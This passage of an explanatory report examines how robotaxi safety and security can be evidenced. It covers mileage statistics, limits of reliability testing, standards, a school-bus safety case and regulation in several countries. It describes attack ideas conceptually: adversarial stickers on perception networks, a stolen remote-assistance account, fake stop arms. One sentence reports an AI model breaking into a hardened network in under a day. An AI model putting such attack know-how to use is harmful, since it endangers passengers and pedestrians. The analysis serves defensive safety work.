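The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. Chance alone typically moves the fleet's count by about 10, compared with the difference of 25, and over fewer miles it could easily hide the improvement.

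Proving that a fleet is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles of driving. The same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for a fleet that halves the death rate, so large improvements are much easier to prove. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

When Waymo was providing 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles without a fatality. At its current 4 million miles a week, Waymo covers that distance in less than a year and a half. More recently, according to Zipper, Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. Waymo would need about eight more years to reach that total at its present pace, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

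Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. To provide indirect evidence, its researchers simulated past fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but simulations of past crashes can't include new kinds that a robotaxi might cause.

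Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars' safety by test driving before selling them to the public. Waymo's history supports this conclusion, because the company gathered its evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. The public was therefore exposed to any risk before anyone could measure it. Driving more miles also can't show how well a fleet would withstand an attack.

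### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, some of them with a human supervisor in the car. Neither company had published the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. Zoox's crash rate would have been higher than human drivers' if its 10 crashes had happened over 2 million miles, but lower than Waymo's if they had happened over 10 million.

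Tesla's robotaxi service began after the period the study covers. A spokesperson for IIHS told Zipper in January 2026 that there wasn't enough data to draw conclusions about Tesla's or Zoox's services. Outsiders can estimate Tesla's mileage from its announcements, but to calculate a crash rate they also need to know how many of those miles were driven with a safety monitor in the car, and in which cities. Tesla's driver-assistance record can't substitute for this data, because a human driver prevents some of the crashes in those cars.

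The American reporting order doesn't cover driving in China. Baidu and its competitors publish ride counts and total distances, but these are little use without a matching public list of crashes and a local human benchmark. After the Wuhan stoppage, for example, outsiders had no crash database where they could check how many cars had been hit.

The remedy in the United States is fairly simple. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles each month by location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want one main record per crash and the injury scale that police use. They read every crash description by hand, which will not be possible as fleets grow.

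## What would a convincing case for safety and security contain?

Crash records for new software exist only after it is on the road. Before releasing an update, a developer therefore needs other reasons to expect that its cars will drive safely, and outsiders need a way to check those reasons. The usual way to set them out is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear and rail industries used safety cases long before robotaxi developers did.

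### Where testing runs out

Testing can show that software seldom fails, but showing that it almost never fails would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a typical aircraft requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that good would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so a single copy on a test bench would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

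Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input was 98% after testers removed one bug and 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Combining two weaker programs doesn't solve this problem either. Like the braking computer and its backup, they may fail together once in 10 million hours instead of once in 10 billion. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, so the developer would believe the pair was a thousand times more reliable than it is. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which the car industry's ISO 26262 is based, acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate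 such reliability.

Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At the fatal crash rate that IIHS found for human drivers in four urban areas, a car averaging 20 miles an hour would be in one about every 2.3 million hours. Waymo's fleet drives that many hours in about 11 weeks. So a company with a large fleet can test whether its cars match human drivers, but only if their software stays the same for long enough, which it usually doesn't.

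Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by another route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A release with no serious crashes so far therefore has only even odds of driving the same distance again without one. After 19 million miles without a serious crash, it would have a 95% chance of getting through the next million, but only a 50% chance of getting through the next 19 million. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence can claim better odds, and a safety case has to supply those reasons.

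### What updates and attackers do to old evidence

A repair can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without the repair causing trouble. Even a good track record gives limited confidence in the next release. If a company's last 18 releases were all safe, and the observer knows nothing else about the company, their formula gives a chance of (18 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 95%, that the next one will be safe. That leaves a 5% chance of a dangerous release, which is far too high.

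Evidence about an earlier version of the software keeps more of its value when the change is small. For example, an update to the passenger's screen should hardly affect how the car brakes. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, and retraining makes the comparison harder.

Mileage is even weaker evidence of security. Predictions from mileage work only if future failures resemble past ones. A fleet that drives 100 million miles before anybody tries to deceive its cameras has not been tested against that attack. And when the developer blocks one attack, the attacker looks for another, so the next failure is likely to differ from those on record.

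### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with faults, meaning parts that break and mistakes in design or code. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Texas Instruments (2020), which sells chips to car makers, lists the limits for random hardware failures as 100 per billion hours at levels B and C and 10 per billion hours at level D. At level D, faults that no safeguard catches and that could cause the hazard on their own may make up at most 1% of the hardware's failure rate.

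A limit of 10 failures per billion hours allows about one failure every four and a half years in a fleet of 4,000 cars that each run for 15 hours a day. The limit is an average over the equipment's working life, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) explains, so the rate may be higher in old cars.

For software, ISO 26262 prescribes working methods that get stricter as the hazard gets worse, but it sets no numerical target. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its methods proves about the finished system. ISO 26262 also excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it (ISO, 2011). A computer could therefore meet every hardware target while running a neural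 network that misses a school bus's stop arm in low sun.

ISO 21448 covers that gap. Developers look for triggering conditions, sort driving scenes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to reduce the number of hazardous ones. They can test the known hazards but can only estimate how many unknown ones remain. If 20 of the last 1,000 hazardous scenes were of a kind nobody had catalogued, roughly 2% of the next ones will probably be new too. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, describes a similar use of the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up. The method is harder to apply to learned models because retraining can make a scene hazardous again after the developer has classified it as safe.

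ISO/SAE 21434 covers security engineering from a vehicle's first design to its scrapping. Its core is threat analysis, in which the developer works out what an attacker could do, how hard it would be and how much harm would follow. It doesn't set a limit in attacks per hour, and it's hard to see what such a limit would mean. Luca Arnaboldi, a cyber security researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the journalist Adam Green, in *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, that he can't calculate the probability that somebody will decide to put a rock on the road. But a rock put there deliberately poses the same hazard to the car as one that fell there by accident. Green also reports that such frameworks mostly rely on failure modes that engineers can define in advance for each component, which suits a gateway better than a neural network.

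The newest document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers wrong outputs from AI components as well as their systematic errors and hardware faults. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but it doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which self-driving cars rely on heavily. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

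UL 4600, a 2020 American standard written mainly by Koopman, covers the whole safety argument. It requires a developer to write a safety case, have an independent assessor review it and keep it up to date with data from the road. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, including several about machine learning, but it doesn't set a minimum for how safely the car must drive. A developer can therefore meet the standard with a weak safety target if the assessor accepts the reasons for it.

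### A small safety case for school buses

The main claim in a safety case should be specific enough for evidence to disprove it. "The car stops for school buses" is too vague because it doesn't specify where, how reliably or with which software. A better claim is that cars running a named software release in Austin illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 of the school buses they meet with active signals. The table divides this claim into parts. Engineers call a finding that would undermine a claim a defeater.

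| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects active signals in time to stop | Recordings of every bus model, from every approach, in all permitted light and weather | A lamp pattern that the network often misses |
| Once stopped, the car waits until the signals are off | Review of the planning rules, and simulated conflicts between them | Another rule that outranks waiting |
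| Wrong advice can't send the car past the bus | Trials with deliberately wrong answers from remote workers | A car that drives on after a wrong "No" |
| The evidence applies to the software on the road | A full rerun of the tests before each release | A change to shared software without a rerun |
| The company notices violations | Comparison of its own count with the bus cameras' | A violation that only a bus camera recorded |

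The case also assumes that the buses' lamps work, that the recordings include the kinds of street where the cars drive, and that the district won't switch to a new type of bus without telling the company. Somebody has to check these assumptions too, since a false one can invalidate the claim even if every test was sound.

Waymo's problems with school buses provided real examples of several of these defeaters. For instance, the exchange on 12 January 2026 that the NTSB described would defeat the sub-claim about wrong advice.

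Dividing the claim doesn't reduce the testing it needs. If detection, waiting and remote advice may each use up a third of the permitted violations, the network can miss only one active bus in 30,000. Showing that would take about 90,000 recorded encounters without a miss, three times as many as for the whole claim. The sub-claims are useful for narrowing down the cause of a failure and identifying which tests an update makes out of date.

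Reviewers also need to check whether one piece of evidence is being used to support more claims than it can. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models as reviewers of safety cases, including one for a component of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts where other road users will go. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the same test logs supported two claims, one about design and one about operation, and might not cover both. Its response didn't follow the specified format, but the objection was sensible. The school bus case would have the same weakness if the company used the same recordings to measure detection and to check its monitoring, because neither check would cover a bus missing from the recordings.

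Sometimes a developer can change the design so that there is less to prove. Koopman suggests that Waymo could treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, regardless of its lights. The car would then only have to recognise a large yellow bus, which is much easier than reading its signals from the side at dusk. However, the car would also wait needlessly behind parked buses.

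### The same case with an attacker in it

Suppose an attacker wants a car to drive past a school bus that has its signals on. A high detection rate on ordinary buses isn't enough to show that the car is safe, because the attacker can search for a sticker or a light that makes the network miss the signals. The developer has to argue that this search would take too much effort, or that another sensor would catch the error. The research gives little support for such an argument. Curran and colleagues found that defences against sensor attacks are typically hard to prove secure, and that researchers measure the success of attacks in too many different ways to compare them.

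The sub-claim about waiting holds only while the car runs genuine code, so it now depends on code signing and on the machines that build the software. The sub-claim about wrong advice has to cover both a tired worker who makes an occasional mistake and an attacker who uses a stolen account to answer "No" to every car in the city. An intruder could also delete the company's record of violations, which makes the bus cameras more valuable as evidence because the company doesn't control them.

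A fake stop arm on a parked van could also hold up every robotaxi on the street. The case therefore needs an extra sub-claim that a car can turn around or call for help without passing a real school bus.

Developers can use threat analysis to rank these attacks. A thief using the stolen account could cause a child's death. The developer rates the difficulty of the attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the thief would need. A stolen password and the right moment might be enough, so the risk is high. If the car drove on only when its own cameras also detected no active bus, the thief would have to deceive the cameras at the same moment, and the risk rating would fall. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's security criterion weighs the difficulty of an attack against its consequences, and includes how likely anyone is to attempt it only if that information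 is available.

These ratings go out of date. An analysis that assumed experts would need several months to break into a hardened office network would need redoing now that GPT-6.2 Astra has done it in under a day, even if the car's software had not changed.

Exponent (2025), which sells engineering advice, recommends that safety and security teams analyse hazards together, so that spoofed and broken sensors appear in the same list. It also describes a conflict between patching quickly and validating safety. A serious security hole may need a fix within hours, but the sub-claim about the software on the road requires rerunning all the tests. A developer can ease the conflict by keeping communications software separate from driving software, so that the evidence for one remains largely valid when the other is patched.

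### A simple checker over a complicated planner

A separate checker that vetoes dangerous paths can also make the safety case easier to argue. The learned planner is too complex to verify completely, but the checker may be simple enough to contain no mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that evidence about the probability that a program is perfect would bring definite advantages when a complex program is paired with a simple one.

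Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and engineers are justifiably 99% sure that the checker is perfect. The expected rate at which dangerous paths get through is then at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million hours. This estimate is more cautious than multiplying two failure rates, because it assumes that an imperfect checker would fail every time the planner did. But the 1% is a doubt about one particular checker, and if that checker is imperfect, the real rate could be as high as one in 10,000 hours.

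In 2017, researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published a set of rules that such a checker could enforce, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule gives the smallest gap from which a car can always stop behind another:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The rear car reacts after a time ρ and may accelerate at up to a until then. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

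The mathematics is right, but the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. If the front car is actually travelling at 10 metres a second and the sensors measure 20, the checker will accept a gap of 40 metres when the formula requires 59. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings rather than to the system in the real world. Developers can choose more cautious numbers, but then the gaps grow, other drivers cut in and the car keeps slowing down to restore the gap.

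A checker for school buses also depends on perception, so it needs a source of information that fails for different reasons than the planner's network. Koopman mentions that the Austin district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, and that school districts publish their stops with estimated times. A checker that used the buses' reported positions could make a car slow down and look for a bus its cameras had missed. An attacker might falsify the positions, but if the checker can only add caution, the worst result would be slow or stationary cars.

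### Simulation as evidence

A simulator could put a car through a million school bus encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage with children. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They added that the doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted.

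Suppose the sun is low behind the bus in 1% of real encounters, and the simulator doesn't reproduce the glare. If the car misses half of those buses, it will fail in one of every 200 real encounters, and millions more runs of the same simulator can't reveal the problem.

The best way to check the simulator is to see whether it reproduces violations that have already happened. Waymo could simulate the 19 encounters that the Austin district had listed by November 2025, using the software the cars were running at the time. If the simulated cars stop properly, the simulator is missing whatever caused the violations, and a good result for the repaired software is weak evidence that the repair works.

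Waymo uses simulation mainly to predict crashes. According to Favarò and colleagues, one test puts the software into conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. Another test combines real and simulated collisions into a predicted rate per million miles. The driver model is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver used in Waymo's public crash figures, so the scores would be useful to see, but Waymo's account of the method doesn't include them.

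### Predictions that the road can contradict

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release as a check on whether the cars meet the metrics used to approve them. To limit the harm if its safety prediction is wrong, the company also introduces a release in phases, caps the miles the fleet may drive with it, and can suspend all or part of the service.

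This works best if the company writes down beforehand what result would count as failure. If it predicts one violation in 10,000 school bus encounters, it should expect about two in the first 20,000. Six or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the prediction were correct, so six would be a good threshold for withdrawing the release. Without such a threshold, a company can keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

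Monitoring also has to find the violations. Koopman argues that Waymo should have known about its school bus problem before somebody in Atlanta caught it on camera. A car that doesn't recognise a stop arm won't report that it has passed one, so the company needs a second system to search the recordings afterwards. That system can be slower and more accurate because it doesn't have to run in real time.

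### Who checks the case?

Waymo has published more about its method than most developers have. Favarò and colleagues, all at Waymo, set out twelve criteria for approving a release, including cybersecurity, collision avoidance, improper stops, obeying traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. A specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did to its first driverless service.

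The safety case examines whether this process is credible. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) presented the approach, and Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes separate checks on the credibility of the arguments, the evidence and how staff carry out the process. A team that didn't develop the release methods writes the case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. That should catch some mistakes, but all of these people work for a company that wants to expand.

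Waymo hired TÜV SÜD as an outside auditor. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed its safety case policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance and ISO 15026-2, a standard for this type of argument. The company announced the result in November 2025, the same month in which it was sending out its first fix for the school bus problem. Both could happen because the audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, and a well-managed case can still contain a false claim.

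Even cases that experts have examined at great expense often contain false claims. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and that this need not involve dishonesty. A reviewer should therefore start by trying to defeat the case rather than confirming it is complete.

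Koopman calls the school bus incidents a "collapse of Waymo's safety argument". His criticism is better supported when applied to the release process, because a software change broke something the cars needed to do, and violations continued after Waymo said it had fixed them. It goes too far if it includes the injury record, which still shows far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Favarò and colleagues describe measuring obedience to priority traffic rules by success per encounter. Waymo hasn't made public whether it applied that measure to the August 2025 release, or what the result was.

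Koopman and Waymo also disagree about what the case should prove. Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation. Favarò and colleagues agree that individual situations matter as well as averages, and say a single event has blocked a release before. But no single criterion has priority in their process, and the Safety Board combines all twelve by judgement. Since Waymo keeps its targets private, an outsider can't tell whether an excellent crash rate could outweigh a poor result around school buses.

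Waymo has reasons for some of this secrecy. A company spokesperson said in a 2023 statement quoted by The Verge Today that full safety cases usually go to regulators because they contain sensitive and business-critical information. Publishing an attack that still works would also help attackers. But a target of one violation in 10,000 encounters, and the measured result for each release, would reveal very little about how the software works. Waymo could publish those and show the code and the threat analysis to an assessor in confidence. Littlewood and Strigini urged engineers in 2011 to find ways to counter the market's incentives for secrecy, partly because without shared results nobody learns which methods of building and checking software work.

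An assessor would need more freedom than an auditor who compares documents with a standard. Koopman thinks it reasonable for school districts to want to watch Waymo validate its next repair. An independent assessor could go further by hiring a school bus, parking it at dusk on a street the company hadn't chosen, and counting how many cars stopped.

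## What does the law require before and after a driverless car is deployed?

Whether an outsider examines a company's safety case before its cars carry passengers depends mainly on the country. In the European Union, Britain, Japan and China, a manufacturer needs official approval for a new type of vehicle before selling it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate them afterwards and order a recall.

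Under both approaches, the company produces nearly all the evidence. The rules differ in who checks it, whether it must cover security, and what happens when the company changes the software.

| Rules | Who checks, and when | Security | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | National authority, before sale and then periodically | The subject of Regulation 155 | Company assesses the change and reports it if it affects the approval |
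| UN regulation on automated driving | National authority, before sale | Mostly left to Regulation 155 | Countries still discussing which updates need a new review |
| British Act of 2024 | Government, before use | Mostly through vehicle approval | Government can change or suspend the authorisation |
| China | Government, before sale | Separate mandatory standard | Changes to automated driving need approval |
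| US federal rules | NHTSA, after sale, if it investigates | Only if a flaw counts as a safety defect | No approval, but a repair of a defect is a recall |
| California | State, before deployment | Company certifies it | Approval mainly for a wider operating domain |

### Approval for security

A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) develops UN vehicle regulations. Countries that apply a regulation generally accept each other's approvals. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security company VicOne.

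A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find risks, test defences and respond to attacks. The certificate lasts for up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks for each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers and outside servers, and show how it has reduced them. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the approval authority or a testing body checks the documents and tests a vehicle, focusing on the risks rated high. The manufacturer assigns these ratings, so a risk it wrongly rates low may get little testing.

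An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, including a dishonest employee with access to the servers, stolen signing keys, software altered before the update process begins, and false satellite signals. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any of these threats. The manufacturer must also be able to detect attacks and keep data for investigating them. This requirement would have addressed Miller's complaint that the Jeep did not detect his attack.

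The regulation fits attacks on neural networks less well. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a stop sign doesn't touch any of these. The annex mentions interference with sensors, but not printed patches or poisoned training data. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so a strict authority could demand evidence about stickers, though a lenient one might not. Authorities have to share their assessment methods and can comment on each other's, which makes it somewhat harder for a manufacturer to seek out a lenient authority.

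After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. It must also deal with serious weaknesses within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no specific deadline, even though AI may now help attackers work faster.

### Approval for updates

Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, explained that Regulation 156 is meant to keep a car's software consistent with the car's approval throughout its life. For each update, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed its tests. The manufacturer must also check whether the old test results still cover the changed vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the approval authority can accept the change or ask for more tests.

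The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes both regulations as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Its staff assess the manufacturer's management systems and interview people, so they may never examine a particular software release closely.

A retrained neural network counts as a new version that needs validating and assessing again, according to a document on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. That is stricter than treating retraining as routine maintenance, but strict rules can still miss faults. In August 2025, a Waymo software release led cars to pass stopped school buses. Regulation 156 would have required Waymo to list the functions that the change might affect. This would probably have made little difference, because engineers who thought to list school buses would probably have tested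 for them anyway.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulations 155 and 156 don't cover how well a car drives, but in June 2026 the UNECE forum approved a regulation that does. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an earlier estimate of about a month.

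Manufacturers will have to pass an audit of their safety management, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their cars on the road. The cars must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

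A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained, at a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the regulation relies more on these requirements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense because nobody can specify the task of driving completely. But an approval is then only as reliable as the authority's review of the safety case, and an authority with few machine-learning engineers may struggle to find a weak argument in a long document.

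The drafting group has yet to resolve some of the problems that robotaxis have already had. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group was still considering in May how large an update must be to need a new review, and the European Commission has since proposed that the next phase include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. San Francisco asked for much the same thing after its blackout.

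The European Union approves driverless vehicles but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. At that rate, a company with a single type of robotaxi would need almost three years to register a fleet as large as Waymo's. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set out requirements that allow the limit to be lifted first for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

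### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, in addition to vehicle approval. Authorisation uses safety principles designed to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's public benchmark, and harder to measure.

For each authorised vehicle, a company is responsible for how it drives. If the car has a person who may need to take over, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but remains responsible for matters like insurance. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the trip.

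The British Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the government or to provide false information, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously injured. Cruise paid penalties for its incomplete and false crash reports. Under the British Act, senior managers could also be prosecuted.

Britain has one of the most complete laws on driverless cars but almost no experience of applying it. The government planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

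### China after Wuhan

China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, four months after the stoppage in Wuhan. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. A Chinese delegate told the UN forum that the country's rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

When a Level 4 car can't continue, the standard requires it to be able to change lanes and aim for a safe area or the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if the failure is too severe for it to go further. Whether the standard would have forbidden the stops on Wuhan's ring roads depends on how severe the fault was, and Baidu hasn't published the cause.

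Separate mandatory standards on cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Since 2021, manufacturers have needed approval before they add or update automated driving functions over the air. The approval requirement gives officials more control over each release than Regulation 156 does, but it could delay an urgent repair.

### Zoox, Tesla and the missing brake pedal

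America's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, but none specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. Waymo can install its system in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without asking NHTSA to approve the software.

A company may need federal permission to deploy a driverless car if it removes the controls. Zoox's robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and no driver's seat. The company petitioned for an exemption, and on 29 July 2026 NHTSA let it deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis commercially in each of the next two years. NHTSA had found them as safe as equivalent vehicles that meet the waived standards, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Zoox can't sell them to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate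 stops.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems exceed what the standards require, but that the agency would "still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". So NHTSA compared the equipment before granting the exemption and will judge the driving mainly by what happens on the road.

Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard. The company began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Investigators will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

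A company might argue that a rule about what the driver sees in a mirror isn't "applicable" to a car with no driver. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it could interpret "driver" to mean the software in some standards. But it said interpretation couldn't remove the requirement for a foot-operated brake control, so a car without one would need an exemption or a new rule. NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings over the past year, including on brake pedals and mirrors, and the existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

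*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which asked NHTSA for permission first. But Zoox had earlier done the same as Tesla. It certified its own vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA investigated. The agency closed that case only in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides.

An inquiry doesn't require a company to suspend its service, and Tesla continued to register Cybercabs in Texas. If NHTSA rules against Tesla, the ruling will establish that the car needs a brake pedal or an exemption, but it won't determine whether the car stops for school buses.

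NHTSA's advice on security is voluntary, and a company doesn't have to prove that its cars resist attack before selling them. The agency can still treat a security flaw as a safety defect, as it did with the Jeep. A company can also change how thousands of cars drive through a software update without getting approval, but it has to file a recall if the update repairs a safety defect.

### Would approval have worked better?

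The American approach let Waymo build up a driving record that no authority could have demanded before deployment. A European regulator deciding on a robotaxi in 2027 can use the evidence from American streets.

The public bore the risk in the meantime, though, and the US system is slow to react. More than a year after the first report about school buses, NHTSA was still examining whether the repair had worked. An approval authority might also have missed the fault, but it could at least have made approval conditional on how the cars performed around school buses, and withdrawn it if Waymo fell short.

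In practice, the Zoox exemption resembles the EU's small series, since both allow a limited number of vehicles with official permission. A cap is a reasonable way to limit risk while evidence builds up, and it would work better if regulators announced beforehand what results would lead them to raise or lower it.

The United States may move a little closer to approval. It takes part in a parallel UN agreement, under which countries are expected to start adopting a global regulation once the UN forum endorses it, or explain why they can't. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a safety case and monitoring after deployment among the draft's requirements. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

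### Congress and California

Congress has been trying to pass a law on automated driving since at least 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate didn't. A 2026 bill with the same name would require companies to have a safety case and would raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

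States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, a company needs separate DMV permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. It must certify that its cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks, but the DMV doesn't normally check this by trying to hack them. The company needs an amended permit to drive on new kinds of road, but not to send out most software updates.

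California has the advantage of reacting quickly. In November, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways without waiting for a federal recall. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. When emergency officials mark an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

### Banning suppliers by country

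The US Department of Commerce instead addresses security by restricting suppliers. A rule it finalized in January 2025 bans the sale of new passenger cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must declare that they comply and keep supporting records.

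This rule addresses the danger that a government orders a supplier to sign and send out a malicious update, which code signing can't prevent. It bans Chinese communications modules regardless of how well they are protected, and it doesn't require American ones to be secure.

The rule also has gaps. Its part on automated driving covers only software, so a company can still buy Chinese lidars. Software from before 17 March 2026 is exempt as long as no Chinese or Russian supplier maintains or changes it afterwards. A carmaker that relies on this exemption may have to find someone other than the original supplier to fix a flaw in old code.

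### Who pays when nobody was driving?

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. She can't claim that a driver was careless, as she could after an ordinary crash, and she would struggle to show which of the several million numbers in the taxi's neural network was wrong.

Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer is liable for an accident caused by an automated vehicle while it drives itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, but may still have to dispute with the insurer whether the car caused the accident. The insurer can limit its liability if the accident happened because the insured person had failed to install a safety-critical update. The Act has no exception for hacking, but an insurer could argue that a car steered by a hacker isn't driving itself.

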